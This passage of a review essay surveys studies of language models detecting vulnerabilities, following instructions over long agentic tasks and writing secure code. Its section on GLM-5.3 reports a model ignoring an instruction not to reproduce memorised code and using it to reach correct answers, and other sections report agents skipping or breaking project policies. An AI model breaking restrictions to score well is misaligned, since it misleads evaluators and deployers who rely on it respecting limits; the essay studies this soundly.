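Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through online services and ran another 61 themselves. They used five published sets of pairs and a larger set of their own, and took the majority verdict of three runs. On PrimeVul, the seven models got both answers right for 7 to 18 per cent of pairs. The results below are for 1,000 pairs from the larger set, which includes some PrimeVul pairs.

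| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
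| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, at 67.2 per cent, but it would have scored almost the same by calling every function vulnerable. Of all 68 models, 37 had a net score statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The models' main problem was that they usually gave both versions of the code the same verdict. When the verdicts differed, Opus 4.8 had them the right way round 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for Grok 4.3 and only 65 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B still gets more pairs right than Opus 4.8, partly because its answers vary more. If a larger model changes its verdict, that is therefore decent evidence that the edit mattered, but an unchanged verdict is little evidence that it didn't.

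These scores probably understate what the models can do. The prompt asked for the verdict before the justification, so only models that reason before answering could work through the code first. The models also saw each function without the surrounding code, which makes some pairs impossible to decide. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs.

Systems that go over the code several times do better. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that agents debating each function got both answers right on 40 per cent of PrimeVul's pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite another system that reached 64 per cent by first working out what the code is supposed to guarantee.

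The text of the functions does contain usable clues. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally while reading a function. When the vulnerable and patched versions were similar in length, the classifier rated the vulnerable one as riskier 78 per cent of the time in the median case. The written verdicts of the six models they compared directly were at or near chance. However, most patches add code, and the classifier did little better than chance when the patch removed some, so its result doesn't show that the models had detected the vulnerabilities but failed to report them.

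The same regularity could undermine any test, such as TOSSS, in which the model sees both versions side by side and chooses the safer one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the patched version was longer 87.5 per cent of the time.

### Rewrites that should make no difference

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether rewriting code affects how well models trace it, using the short functions from CRUXEval. They made small changes, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops and adding code that never runs, and separately replaced every name with a common but irrelevant one. GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 99 per cent to about 76 per cent with either change. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99 per cent, but fell only to 96 per cent with the rewrites and 98 per cent with the new names.

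Security verdicts seem more fragile. *SoK* (2025) tested six language models and one older type of model, and found that renaming and fake sanitizers misled all of them. A fake sanitizer is code that looks like a check but protects nothing, like the version of `export` that throws away the cleaned name. The models that did best on unaltered code weren't reliably the hardest to mislead, though seven models are too few to establish much about this.

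*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) applied 14 kinds of change to 1,078 code samples. DeepSeek-R1 called one safe sample vulnerable because a copying function in it had been renamed `vulnerable_strcpy`. As with `clean`, a reader who can't see the function's body must rely mostly on its name, so the mistake is partly due to the test's design. That doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 70B missed a use-after-free after the researchers added a blank line.

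An average can also hide changes in both directions. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), models wrote checks for hardware designs. After renaming, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose by 9.8 points, but 19.5 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong. New names may remove misleading hints in some items and useful ones in others. Studies that rewrite code should therefore report how many correct answers were lost, as well as the change in the average.

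The most demanding test so far used agents that search whole projects. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, on tasks from the benchmark CyberGym. An agent succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. The researchers rewrote the programs using 21 common ways of reorganising code, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. The agents' average success rate fell from 32.8 to 19.1 per cent.

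GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell more after these natural rewrites than after artificial ones such as renaming variables or deleting comments. It was 63.3 per cent on the original programs, 45.0 per cent after artificial rewrites and 36.8 per cent after natural ones. Quadrupling the budget didn't close the gap.

Two successive versions of one networking library did the same thing and had the same flaw, but the later version had two of the relevant function calls in separate places. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version but followed false leads in the later one until its budget ran out.

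There is no general method for proving that two programs behave identically, so Zhu and colleagues relied on testing. They ran each project's own tests on the rewritten code, replayed inputs collected over 48 hours of automatic testing, and confirmed that the original crash still occurred. These checks could miss a rare difference in behaviour, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

A bigger concern is that the study included only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If an agent's success varies by chance from one version of a program to another, this selection favours originals that happened to suit the agent, and almost any other version will look harder. Some of the drop may therefore come from the selection. But the selection can't easily explain why natural rewrites caused a larger drop than artificial ones, because both started from the same tasks.

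### SV-TrustEval-C

The benchmark *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow a program's structure and notice when an edit changes its safety. The researchers started with 377 C files from the Juliet Test Suite, covering 82 CWE entries. Each file has a safe and an unsafe function. They generated 2,583 variants and wrote 9,401 multiple-choice questions of five types.

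| Type | Questions | What such a question might ask about `export` |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: data flow | 2,430 | Does changing `kind` affect `read_file` directly, indirectly or not at all? |
| Structure: control flow | 1,345 | How does changing the condition on line 7 affect `read_file`? |
| Semantics: counterfactual | 3,748 | If we edit the code like this, is it safe, unsafe or impaired? |
| Semantics: goal-driven | 1,159 | Which condition removes the flaw and keeps downloads working? |
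| Semantics: predictive | 719 | Which variant has a path traversal flaw? |

A safe variant does its job without triggering the flaw, and an unsafe one triggers it. An impaired variant avoids the flaw but no longer does its job, as `export` would if it always returned `None`. The generator puts safe, unsafe and impaired pieces of code inside extra conditions that determine which piece runs, so unsafe code can sit on a branch that never executes. A model that calls such a program unsafe has recognised the unsafe code without working out whether it runs.

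Llama 3.1 405B did best on structure. The table shows results for it and three other models, first without worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with them. The last two columns show how often each model correctly judged the original functions.

| Model | Structure, zero-shot | Structure, with examples | Semantics, zero-shot | Semantics, with examples | Unsafe originals | Safe originals |
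|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.58% | 69.14% | 25.59% | 45.20% | 87.00% | 24.14% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.89% | 63.98% | 30.80% | 28.07% | 56.65% | 76.39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.37% | 53.60% | 20.96% | 29.67% | 55.17% | 66.31% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 36.52% | 33.46% | 19.58% | 32.47% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

Li and colleagues also calculated a consistency score for each type of question:

consistency = (questions where the model is right about both the question and the original code) / (all questions of that type)

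For structure and counterfactual questions, a model counts as right about the original code if it correctly judges both the safe and the unsafe function. For goal-driven questions it only has to judge the safe function correctly, and for predictive questions only the unsafe one. Every model's semantic consistency scores averaged below 50 per cent.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is inconsistent, because the score can't exceed the share of questions the model got right on the original code. CodeQwen1.5 called every safe original unsafe, so its consistency on goal-driven questions had to be zero however it answered them. Li and colleagues treat that zero as evidence that the model's goal-driven answers didn't come from understanding. A more informative score would be how often the model was right about the variant when it was right about the original.

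### Were the models only matching patterns?

Li and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on pattern matching than on logical reasoning. Some of their evidence supports this, since many models called code unsafe even when the dangerous part could never run, and several assumed that nearly everything in a program affects everything else.

But Llama's zero-shot score of 25.59 per cent on semantics is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the unweighted average of 45.17 per cent on counterfactual questions, 28.93 per cent on predictive ones and 2.67 per cent on goal-driven ones. Weighted by the number of questions, it would be about 34 per cent. The goal-driven score is far below chance, mostly because the Llama models often chose the "unknown" option. With worked examples, Llama's goal-driven score rose to 29.08 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 31.23 to 1.47 per cent, which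 suggests that the format of the question strongly affected the results.

A more serious limitation is that the models had no room to reason before answering. Li and colleagues capped answers at 50 tokens and left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of its cost and speed. All eleven models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. On the checkpoint benchmark, much newer models scored far lower when their reasoning was turned off or down. A test that asks which of several nested conditions holds, and lets the model write only the answer, is bound to favour quick recognition over reasoning.

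No one seems to have rerun SV-TrustEval-C on 2026 models. Li and colleagues repeated it with code based on 64 pairs from PrimeVul and got similar results, but they used the same generation of models. The newer studies give mixed support to their conclusion that models rely on pattern matching. Verdicts on single functions still depend mostly on text that the vulnerable and patched versions share, which fits that conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro's steady scores on rewritten CRUXEval functions fit it much less well. Rerunning the benchmark on current models with reasoning switched on would help show how much of the original result was due to the test conditions.

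### Has the model seen the test before?

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with public code. Four of the five published pair sets that Cichoń and Dmitruk used are older than every model they tested.

Rewriting a program without changing its meaning, as Lu and colleagues did with the Juliet programs, makes it harder for a model to recall text it has memorized. An edit that changes the correct answer is a stronger test, because the remembered answer is then wrong. For example, a model that remembered `export` as vulnerable would fail on the version that cleans every name.

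GPT-5.2's results on CRUXEval look like contamination. Spiess and colleagues tested models on rewritten functions and, separately, on the original functions with new inputs. With the new inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12 to 79.61 per cent. These inputs can't have been much harder in general, because Gemini 3 Pro and the small GPT-5 Nano scored almost the same on them as on the originals. GPT-5.2 lost a similar amount whichever way the researchers changed the test, as one would expect if it had memorised many of the published answers. However, the researchers used each model's default settings, which may have given GPT-5.2 less room to reason.

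Li and colleagues also suspected contamination. When Llama 3.1 8B saw the safe and unsafe Juliet functions together, its score rose from 60.7 to 86.2 per cent, but on their new variants it fell from 36.9 to 12.3 per cent. They suggest that the model had already seen Juliet, which often puts safe and vulnerable code side by side. A simpler explanation for the rise is that seeing both functions lets a model compare them. The fall on the variants seems to come from stricter scoring, since a model that is right 36.9 per cent of the time on each of two independent questions gets both right only 13.6 per cent of the time.

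Results on rewritten code can't show for certain whether there was contamination. A model may do well because it still recognises a famous vulnerability from its structure after every name has changed, or do badly because the rewritten code is harder to follow.

As another safeguard, Wang and colleagues used only vulnerabilities reported after September 2024, which is later than the training cutoffs of all ten models they tested. That keeps the reports out of the training data, but the vulnerable functions may have been public for years.

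### Does the same question get the same answer twice?

Some verdicts change after an edit only because the model's answers vary from run to run. If a model calls a function vulnerable in 90 per cent of runs, two runs on identical code will disagree 18 per cent of the time. Researchers who run the original and the rewrite only once each would count all of those disagreements as effects of the rewrite. To avoid this, they need to run the unchanged code several times as well.

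Models can give different verdicts on the same code even with the temperature at zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. At that setting, the models that Wang and colleagues tested had an average consistency of 0.96 over repeated runs, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. GPT-4o called one patched function vulnerable in one run out of ten. So when Llama 3.3 70B missed a single flaw after a blank line was added, it could have been chance.

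Repeatability matters more when a model has to search for flaws than when it judges one function. In a June study by Snyk (2026), a company that sells a code scanner, five configurations of Claude reviewed ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. Snyk used its own scanner's 44 findings as the reference, so a finding outside that set wasn't necessarily wrong.

Of the 161 distinct findings that did not match the reference, 80 appeared in only one of five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Of the 158 that matched, 134 appeared in all five. The instability varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 of the unmatched findings, 37 of them in only one run, while Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which recurred.

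The contrast between matched and unmatched findings is probably overstated, because Snyk counted them differently. A finding matched the reference if it named the right type of vulnerability, regardless of the line. But two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they gave the same type, file and line. Snyk would have counted an unmatched flaw reported at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next as two separate findings.

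A repeated finding isn't always correct. In one project, all 25 runs reported that a visitor could tamper with a database query, but the function only printed the query and never contacted a database. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Snyk thinks it is probably real.

Models can miss flaws as consistently as they find them. All 25 runs found the path traversal in a short program that, much like MITRE's example, joined a folder to a file name with no checks. In the largest project, stored file names reached file operations in several places. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every path traversal on that project's reference list in all five runs, so more runs would probably not have found them.

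## Do models keep to their instructions over many steps?

Models usually follow most of their instructions, but over a long task they seldom follow all of them. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as coding agents. The best model met 80 per cent of its individual constraints but met every constraint in only 13 per cent of its turns. Code also tends to be less secure when a user asks for it in several stages, though forgetting a security rule doesn't seem to be the main reason.

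### What the instructions demand

Suppose a client asks an agent to review the whole application around `export`. The request might contain a dozen conditions on the report, such as its length, format and language. The agent can miss any one of these without missing the others, and if it meets eleven, it has still delivered most of what the client wanted.

The request might also require the agent to list the entry points, trace each one to a file operation, and report the paths that skip cleaning, in that order. An entry point that the agent leaves off the list will probably be missing from the traces and the report too.

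For example, a request might begin with a rule not to edit any code. Most steps give the agent no reason to break this rule. It may not be tempted until an hour later, when it has found a flaw that it could fix by changing one line.

### Three scores for the same work

Suppose an agent does the three-step review 100 times. It lists the entry points correctly in 90 reviews, traces them correctly in 72 of those 90, and reports the right paths in 54 of those 72. It never gets a step right after getting an earlier one wrong.

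| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | (90 + 72 + 54) / 300 | 72% |
| All or nothing | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Reporting, given correct earlier steps | 54 / 72 | 75% |

The agent reported the right paths in only 54 of 100 reviews. The client cares most about this figure, because a review with a missing entry point isn't safe to rely on. Someone trying to improve the agent needs the conditional score, which leaves out the runs that went wrong before the reporting step. Of the 46 failures, 28 began before that step, so better reporting could fix at most 18. A conditional score can overstate a model's ability, though, because the runs it leaves out may have been the hardest.

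For separate constraints, the per-step score is likewise the share that the model met. For a standing rule, conditional scoring helps to distinguish forgetting the rule from never having followed it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a four-turn test of this kind. The user asks for a shopping-cart program, then tells the model to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. The third request is unrelated, and the fourth asks for the complete program. The researchers excluded any trial in which the model had already broken the rule by the end of the second turn, so a violation in the final program means that the model followed the rule and later stopped following it.

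### Ordered steps and changing permissions

*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of ordered instructions, included 200 security tasks. Each task describes a system and its access rules, then gives three to five user commands. The model must carry out only the commands that the rules allow. A command may change a password or give someone permission, so it can affect whether a later command is valid.

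Claude 3 Opus followed 92.7 per cent of the security instructions and completed 82 per cent of the tasks. Llama 2 70B followed 71.3 per cent of the instructions but completed only 32 per cent of the tasks. These models are long out of date, but the gap between instructions followed and tasks completed is typical of tasks whose steps must be done in order.

The benchmark also recorded how many instructions a model followed before its first mistake. Claude 3 Opus averaged 3.76, out of about 4.06 instructions per task. That is almost exactly 92.7 per cent, so nearly every instruction it got right came before its first mistake. A model's errors on such a task are therefore far from independent, even if its ability stays the same throughout, because each answer depends on the one before.

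A preliminary experiment gave Chen and colleagues another reason to use ordered steps. They tested three small models on a writing task with six separate constraints, listed in every possible order. The order changed how well the models followed each constraint, and the best position differed between models. Scores on a test with many constraints may therefore depend partly on their order.

### Can a model carry out a plan it is given?

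A model that fails a long review may have chosen the wrong steps, lacked some knowledge about the code, or carried out the steps incorrectly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the last of these by giving the model the plan and the knowledge. The knowledge is a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is a series of words, given at successive turns, and the model only has to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

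Suppose the dictionary gives "apple" as 12, "river" as −30 and "chair" as 45. The correct totals are 12, −18 and 27. If a model answers 12, −8 and 37, it has failed the task at the second turn. But its third turn counts as correct on its own, because 37 is 45 more than −8. Sinha and colleagues call this measure turn accuracy. It scores each update from the model's previous total, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

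Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in the main experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 99 per cent of turns should take 69 turns to fall to that level. The first turn may be a poor guide to accuracy on later turns, because the total starts at zero and the model doesn't have to add anything. A steady accuracy of about 95 per cent per turn would explain the result.

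But accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations, the length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes, by rewriting its earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length was part of the cause. When the researchers put mistakes into the earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they added more mistakes.

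Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. With a correct history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they too made more errors when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

This effect can't explain how soon a model makes its first mistake, because until then it has no mistakes to see. If every step has to be right, the formula only needs the model's accuracy when all its earlier steps are correct. The effect matters for the steps after the first mistake. A reviewer who misreads one of 20 entry points might still get the other 19 right, and the formula would predict that it gets most of them right. A model that copies its own mistakes would get fewer right than the formula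 predicts.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old answers from the conversation also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their work didn't solve the problem completely. In a code review, however, the agent often needs its earlier findings, so it can't simply delete them.

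Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 1,900. This is an easy test of long chains, though, because a model can add numbers in any order but usually has to trace a program's steps in sequence.

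### Many constraints over many turns

Wen and colleagues tested agents on 100 software projects, each with about seven turns. A typical turn has 13 constraints on things like file names, comment length, which tools to use and when to run tests. Some constraints come from the user and others from a policy file in the project. Scripts check the simple constraints, and agents based on language models judge the rest.

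| Turns | GLM-5.2: constraints met | GLM-5.2: turns with all met | Claude Opus 4.6: constraints met | Claude Opus 4.6: turns with all met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 85.8% | 27.6% | 82.4% | 19.0% |
| 3–4 | 80.8% | 9.7% | 79.1% | 6.5% |
| 5–6 | 77.9% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 3.5% |
| 7–8 | 78.0% | 5.8% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 2.6% | 76.2% | 2.3% |

GLM-5.2's score for individual constraints fell by about 10 points from the first turns to the last, while its all-or-nothing score fell to a tenth of its starting value. Some of the second drop probably comes from longer checklists. Each turn can add up to two constraints to those already in force, so even a model with a constant chance of meeting each constraint would meet all of them less often as the project went on.

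GLM-5.2 met all 13 constraints in 12.7 per cent of turns. If its errors had been independent, an 80.4 per cent chance of meeting each constraint would have produced only 6 per cent. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in some turns.

Grading errors also lower the all-or-nothing scores. The automatic checks agreed with people about 92 per cent of the time. If the grader wrongly recorded a failure in half of the disagreements, a turn that met all 13 constraints would get full marks only about half the time. The low scores in the table are therefore better evidence that perfect turns are uncommon than of how uncommon they are.

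In later turns, agents kept following constraints from the project's policy file more reliably than constraints from the user. They had more trouble when the user replaced an earlier constraint than when the user added a new one, perhaps because the old constraint was still in the conversation and interfered with the new one.

### Rules that agents never read

Many software projects now keep instruction files for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found at least one rule in 98.2 per cent of the sets of instructions it examined.

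In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the written policies of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks. They tested four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified. In the prompt, they gave the agent the address of the policies and told it to look at them before starting. Agents violated 43.1 per cent of the policies that applied. Even when an agent produced a working patch, it broke an average of 7.7 policies.

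In 71 per cent of the runs, the agent never tried to fetch the policies, so it had broken an instruction before writing any code. More than half of the attempts to fetch them returned none of the text, sometimes because the harness cut off the reply. The agent received any policy text in only 12.6 per cent of runs.

Dang and colleagues then put the policies in a local file and told the agents to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6 per cent of runs, and average compliance rose by about 9 points, to 66 per cent. Failing to find the rules was part of the problem, but agents still broke about a third of the rules that applied.

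A model can score high on compliance without following instructions. Agents complied with about 84 per cent of the rules on programming style, but supplying those rules raised the score by less than two points, so they were probably mostly writing code as they normally do. Rules that require contributors to disclose the use of AI are a better test, because models don't usually do this unprompted. Agents complied with 15 to 21 per cent of the rules on AI-assisted contributions without the file containing the rules, and with 27 to 31 per cent when they had it.

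Half of the violations in runs with a working patch were visible only in the record of what the agent had done. For example, a project may require contributors to run its tests before saving a change, but the finished patch looks the same whether or not they did. The automatic checks aren't perfect. Two reviewers rejected about one in eight of those they sampled, which is too few to explain most of the violations.

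*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents not told to look for rules read the rule files in only 3.5 per cent of runs, not counting a file that the harness always loads. Developers can instead enforce rules with software rather than rely on the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns a project's instructions into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent with the same rules in the prompt.

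Models may have more trouble keeping to bans than to orders. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models in long sessions increasingly do things they were told not to, while continuing to do what they were told to do. Its suggested remedies include repeating the ban at intervals. But all eight of its rules concern formatting, so it doesn't show whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would decline at the same rate. The models could also see their own earlier violations, so some of the decline may be due to the effect that Sinha and colleagues found.

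### Secure code in three requests

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models write less secure code when a user requests the code in stages. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, starts with 792 single-request tasks from the earlier benchmarks SecCodePLT and BaxBench. GPT-4o rewrote each task as three different conversations of three requests each. The resulting 2,376 conversations cover six programming languages and 27 CWE entries.

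If `export` were one of the original tasks, the conversations might go like this:

- In an expansion task, the user asks for a function that returns one fixed report, then for a choice of reports, and then for other kinds of file.
- In an editing task, the user asks for one fixed file, adjusts how the function returns it, and then decides that visitors should choose the file.
- In a refactoring task, the user describes the whole function at the start, then asks for tidier code that does the same thing.

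The last request always leads to the same goal as the original task, so Rawal and colleagues could reuse that task's tests. Software checked that the new requests still contained details such as the function's name and inputs, and reran GPT-4o if any were missing. Three security experts then reviewed every conversation. At least two agreed that 93.1 per cent contained everything the tests required, and the researchers rewrote the rest.

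The researchers tested 32 models and three coding agents, and scored their programs on function and security together. The table shows the share of final programs that passed both kinds of test.

| Model | Single request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 with the agent Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |
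| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 25.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 18.6% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 23.3% |

Rawal and colleagues report a drop of 20 to 27 per cent, which could refer to either of two results. The first is the average over the three types of conversation, where most of the leading models lost 9 to 12 points, or between a fifth and a quarter of their single-request score. The second is for expansion tasks alone, where the three agents, all running GPT-5, lost 21 to 27 points, which was half of Aider's score. Weak models lost few points because their scores were low to begin with.

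The drop was smallest for refactoring, where the first request contains nearly the whole specification, and largest for expansion, where the model has to assemble the specification from all three requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers set reasoning to a low level, so current models with higher reasoning settings might show a smaller drop.

### Why did the programs get worse?

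A longer conversation alone did not cause the drop. In a control experiment, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks and asked for the whole program in the third. On the part of the benchmark based on SecCodePLT, o4-mini scored 58 per cent in this version and 56.8 per cent with a single request, compared with 38.7 per cent on expansion tasks.

GPT-4o's rewriting could have made the tasks harder by making them longer or less clear. To check this, the researchers joined the three expansion requests into one long request. Three models scored 3 to 5 points lower on it than on the original single request, and 15 to 18 points lower on the three-turn versions. Most of the three-turn drop therefore came from working in stages, with the model's own earlier code in the conversation.

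Another possible cause is a forgotten security rule, and Rawal and colleagues describe two failures this way. In the first, the user wanted a function that signs messages and rejects insecure algorithms. Qwen3-8B got this right in a single request, but its three-turn version accepted insecure algorithms. However, the last request had repeated the rule, so the model didn't need to remember it. In the second, o3 limited the number of messages in a chat room but not their size. The original request mentioned only "established limits", so o3 may have interpreted a vague phrase differently.

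Some prompts also included a reminder of the likely weakness and how to avoid it. If forgetting were the main problem, the reminder should help much more in the last of the three requests than in a single request.

| Model | Single request | Single request with reminder | Expansion | Expansion with reminder in last request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.4% | 54.5% | 30.6% | 35.5% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 53.1% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
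| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 25.5% |

It helped slightly less. Forgetting may still explain some failures, but it can't explain most of the gap between one request and three.

Repeating the reminder in all three requests was often worse than giving it once at the end. In one case, o4-mini wrote a correct list of secure algorithms, then changed how the program loaded them when it got the reminder again. The new code later crashed because it included the name of an algorithm the library didn't have.

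The remaining possible explanation is that the model breaks something while building on its earlier code. Most of the programs that failed the joint test failed because they no longer worked. GPT-5's share of working programs fell from 62.3 per cent with a single request to 46.8 per cent on expansion tasks, which accounts for 15.5 of the 16.5 points it lost on the joint score. The share of Claude Opus 4's working programs that were secure also fell, from 80 to 68 per cent, although the tasks it could still complete may not have been typical.

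Editing existing code seems difficult in itself. When models had to write their second and third answers as changes to the program instead of rewriting it in full, o4-mini's score on editing tasks fell from 48.1 to 37.7 per cent. But part of the drop on expansion tasks may come from the grading, because the researchers joined the code from all three answers before testing it. A fault in the first answer's code could break a final answer that worked by itself.

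Refusals were rare. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7 per cent of expansion and editing tasks, and none of the models refused a single request.

The researchers tested only the final code, so nobody can say at which turn the programs broke. They could find out by testing after every turn. They could also use Sinha and colleagues' method of replacing the model's earlier code with a correct version before the last request. The score would recover if the earlier code had caused the failures, but not if the model was having trouble with the final change.

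### Right answers from broken instructions

A model can also reach the correct answer by breaking an instruction. In October 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, evaluated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results.

In one set of tests, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that can reproduce the original code from memory can detect a change without working out what the program does. The instructions did not prohibit this, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model could find a flaw in unfamiliar code.

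In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Pogorelec doesn't give a rate for these violations.

The instruction was meant to make the test measure discovery, but the runs that broke it measured memory instead. A score that counts only correct answers would still treat these runs as successes. The violations are also worth reporting because a company that gives an agent access to its systems needs to know whether the agent will respect a restriction even when breaking it would lead to the answer. Irregular also warns that rewarding such answers in training could teach models to break instructions more often. A benchmark should therefore report correct answers that followed the rules separately from those that didn't.

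The violations are harder to detect. Irregular could see this one because GLM-5.3 wrote out the remembered code. A model that used its memory without writing anything down would technically comply with the instruction and get full marks. Irregular recommends monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but that too catches only what the model writes. Researchers could also test models on newly written code, which no model can have memorised. Irregular used its *CyScenarioBench* framework for a different part of the evaluation, and lists keeping to constraints among the abilities the framework assesses.

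### When obedience looks like insecurity

The opposite problem occurs when a user asks for something insecure and a benchmark penalizes the model for providing it. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested 12 model configurations on infrastructure code, which describes the servers, storage and network rules that a cloud provider should set up. Shaw used three scanners to check the results for insecure settings, then ran the same scanners on 634 files by human engineers and compared model and human files that declared similar numbers of components.

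The models' files had 3.5 times as many scanner findings per component as the human-written files. But 52 of the 100 prompts specified an insecure setting. One was for a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins. A scanner should flag that port, but the prompt required it to be open, so a finding on such a prompt is evidence that the model followed the instructions.

Shaw therefore reported the results by type of prompt. An outside audit by Chauhan sorted the same prompts with different rules.

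| What the prompt asks for | Prompts (Shaw) | Findings relative to human files (Shaw) | Prompts (Chauhan) | Findings relative to human files (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 | 3.72 times | 49 | 3.73 times |
| A protective setting | 33 | 2.39 times | 41 | 3.38 times |
| A function, with no security setting | 15 | 4.01 times | 10 | 2.50 times |

The models had more findings than the human files even without the insecure requests, so obedience can't explain the whole gap. But only the last row could show what models do when nobody mentions security, and it has too few prompts to be reliable. Moving a few of them between categories changes the figure from 4.01 to 2.50, so Shaw doesn't claim to have measured the models' default behaviour.

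The human comparison has a related weakness, because the engineers weren't responding to these prompts and probably few of them had been told to leave a port open.

The test also gave models little chance to respond as a careful engineer might. An engineer who is asked to open a port to the whole internet could do it and warn the client, or first ask which addresses need access. Shaw's instructions required a single block of code with no commentary, and each request was a single exchange. A model could have put a warning in a code comment, but the scanners would still have counted the open port against the model.

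A fairer test would specify what the user is allowed to ask for, just as a question about `export` has to specify which files administrators are allowed to read.

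## Does unaided tracing still matter when a model can run the code?

Long unaided traces matter much less when a model can run the code, but short ones still matter because an agent has to decide what to run and interpret the result. By December 2026, the best agents could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help, but that success is weak evidence about which skills they used.

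### The objection

A programmer who wanted the value of `path` after line 6 of `export` would probably use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its variables, rather than work it out by hand. An agent can do the same, so a test without tools, like the October 2026 checkpoint benchmark, may measure a skill that nobody uses.

Some results suggest that unaided tracing matters less when a model can run the code. GLM 5.2 solved every CRUXEval task when working as an agent. In the CWM ablation, training on execution traces made a small model far better at predicting outputs but no better at SWE-bench Verified, where it could run the code.

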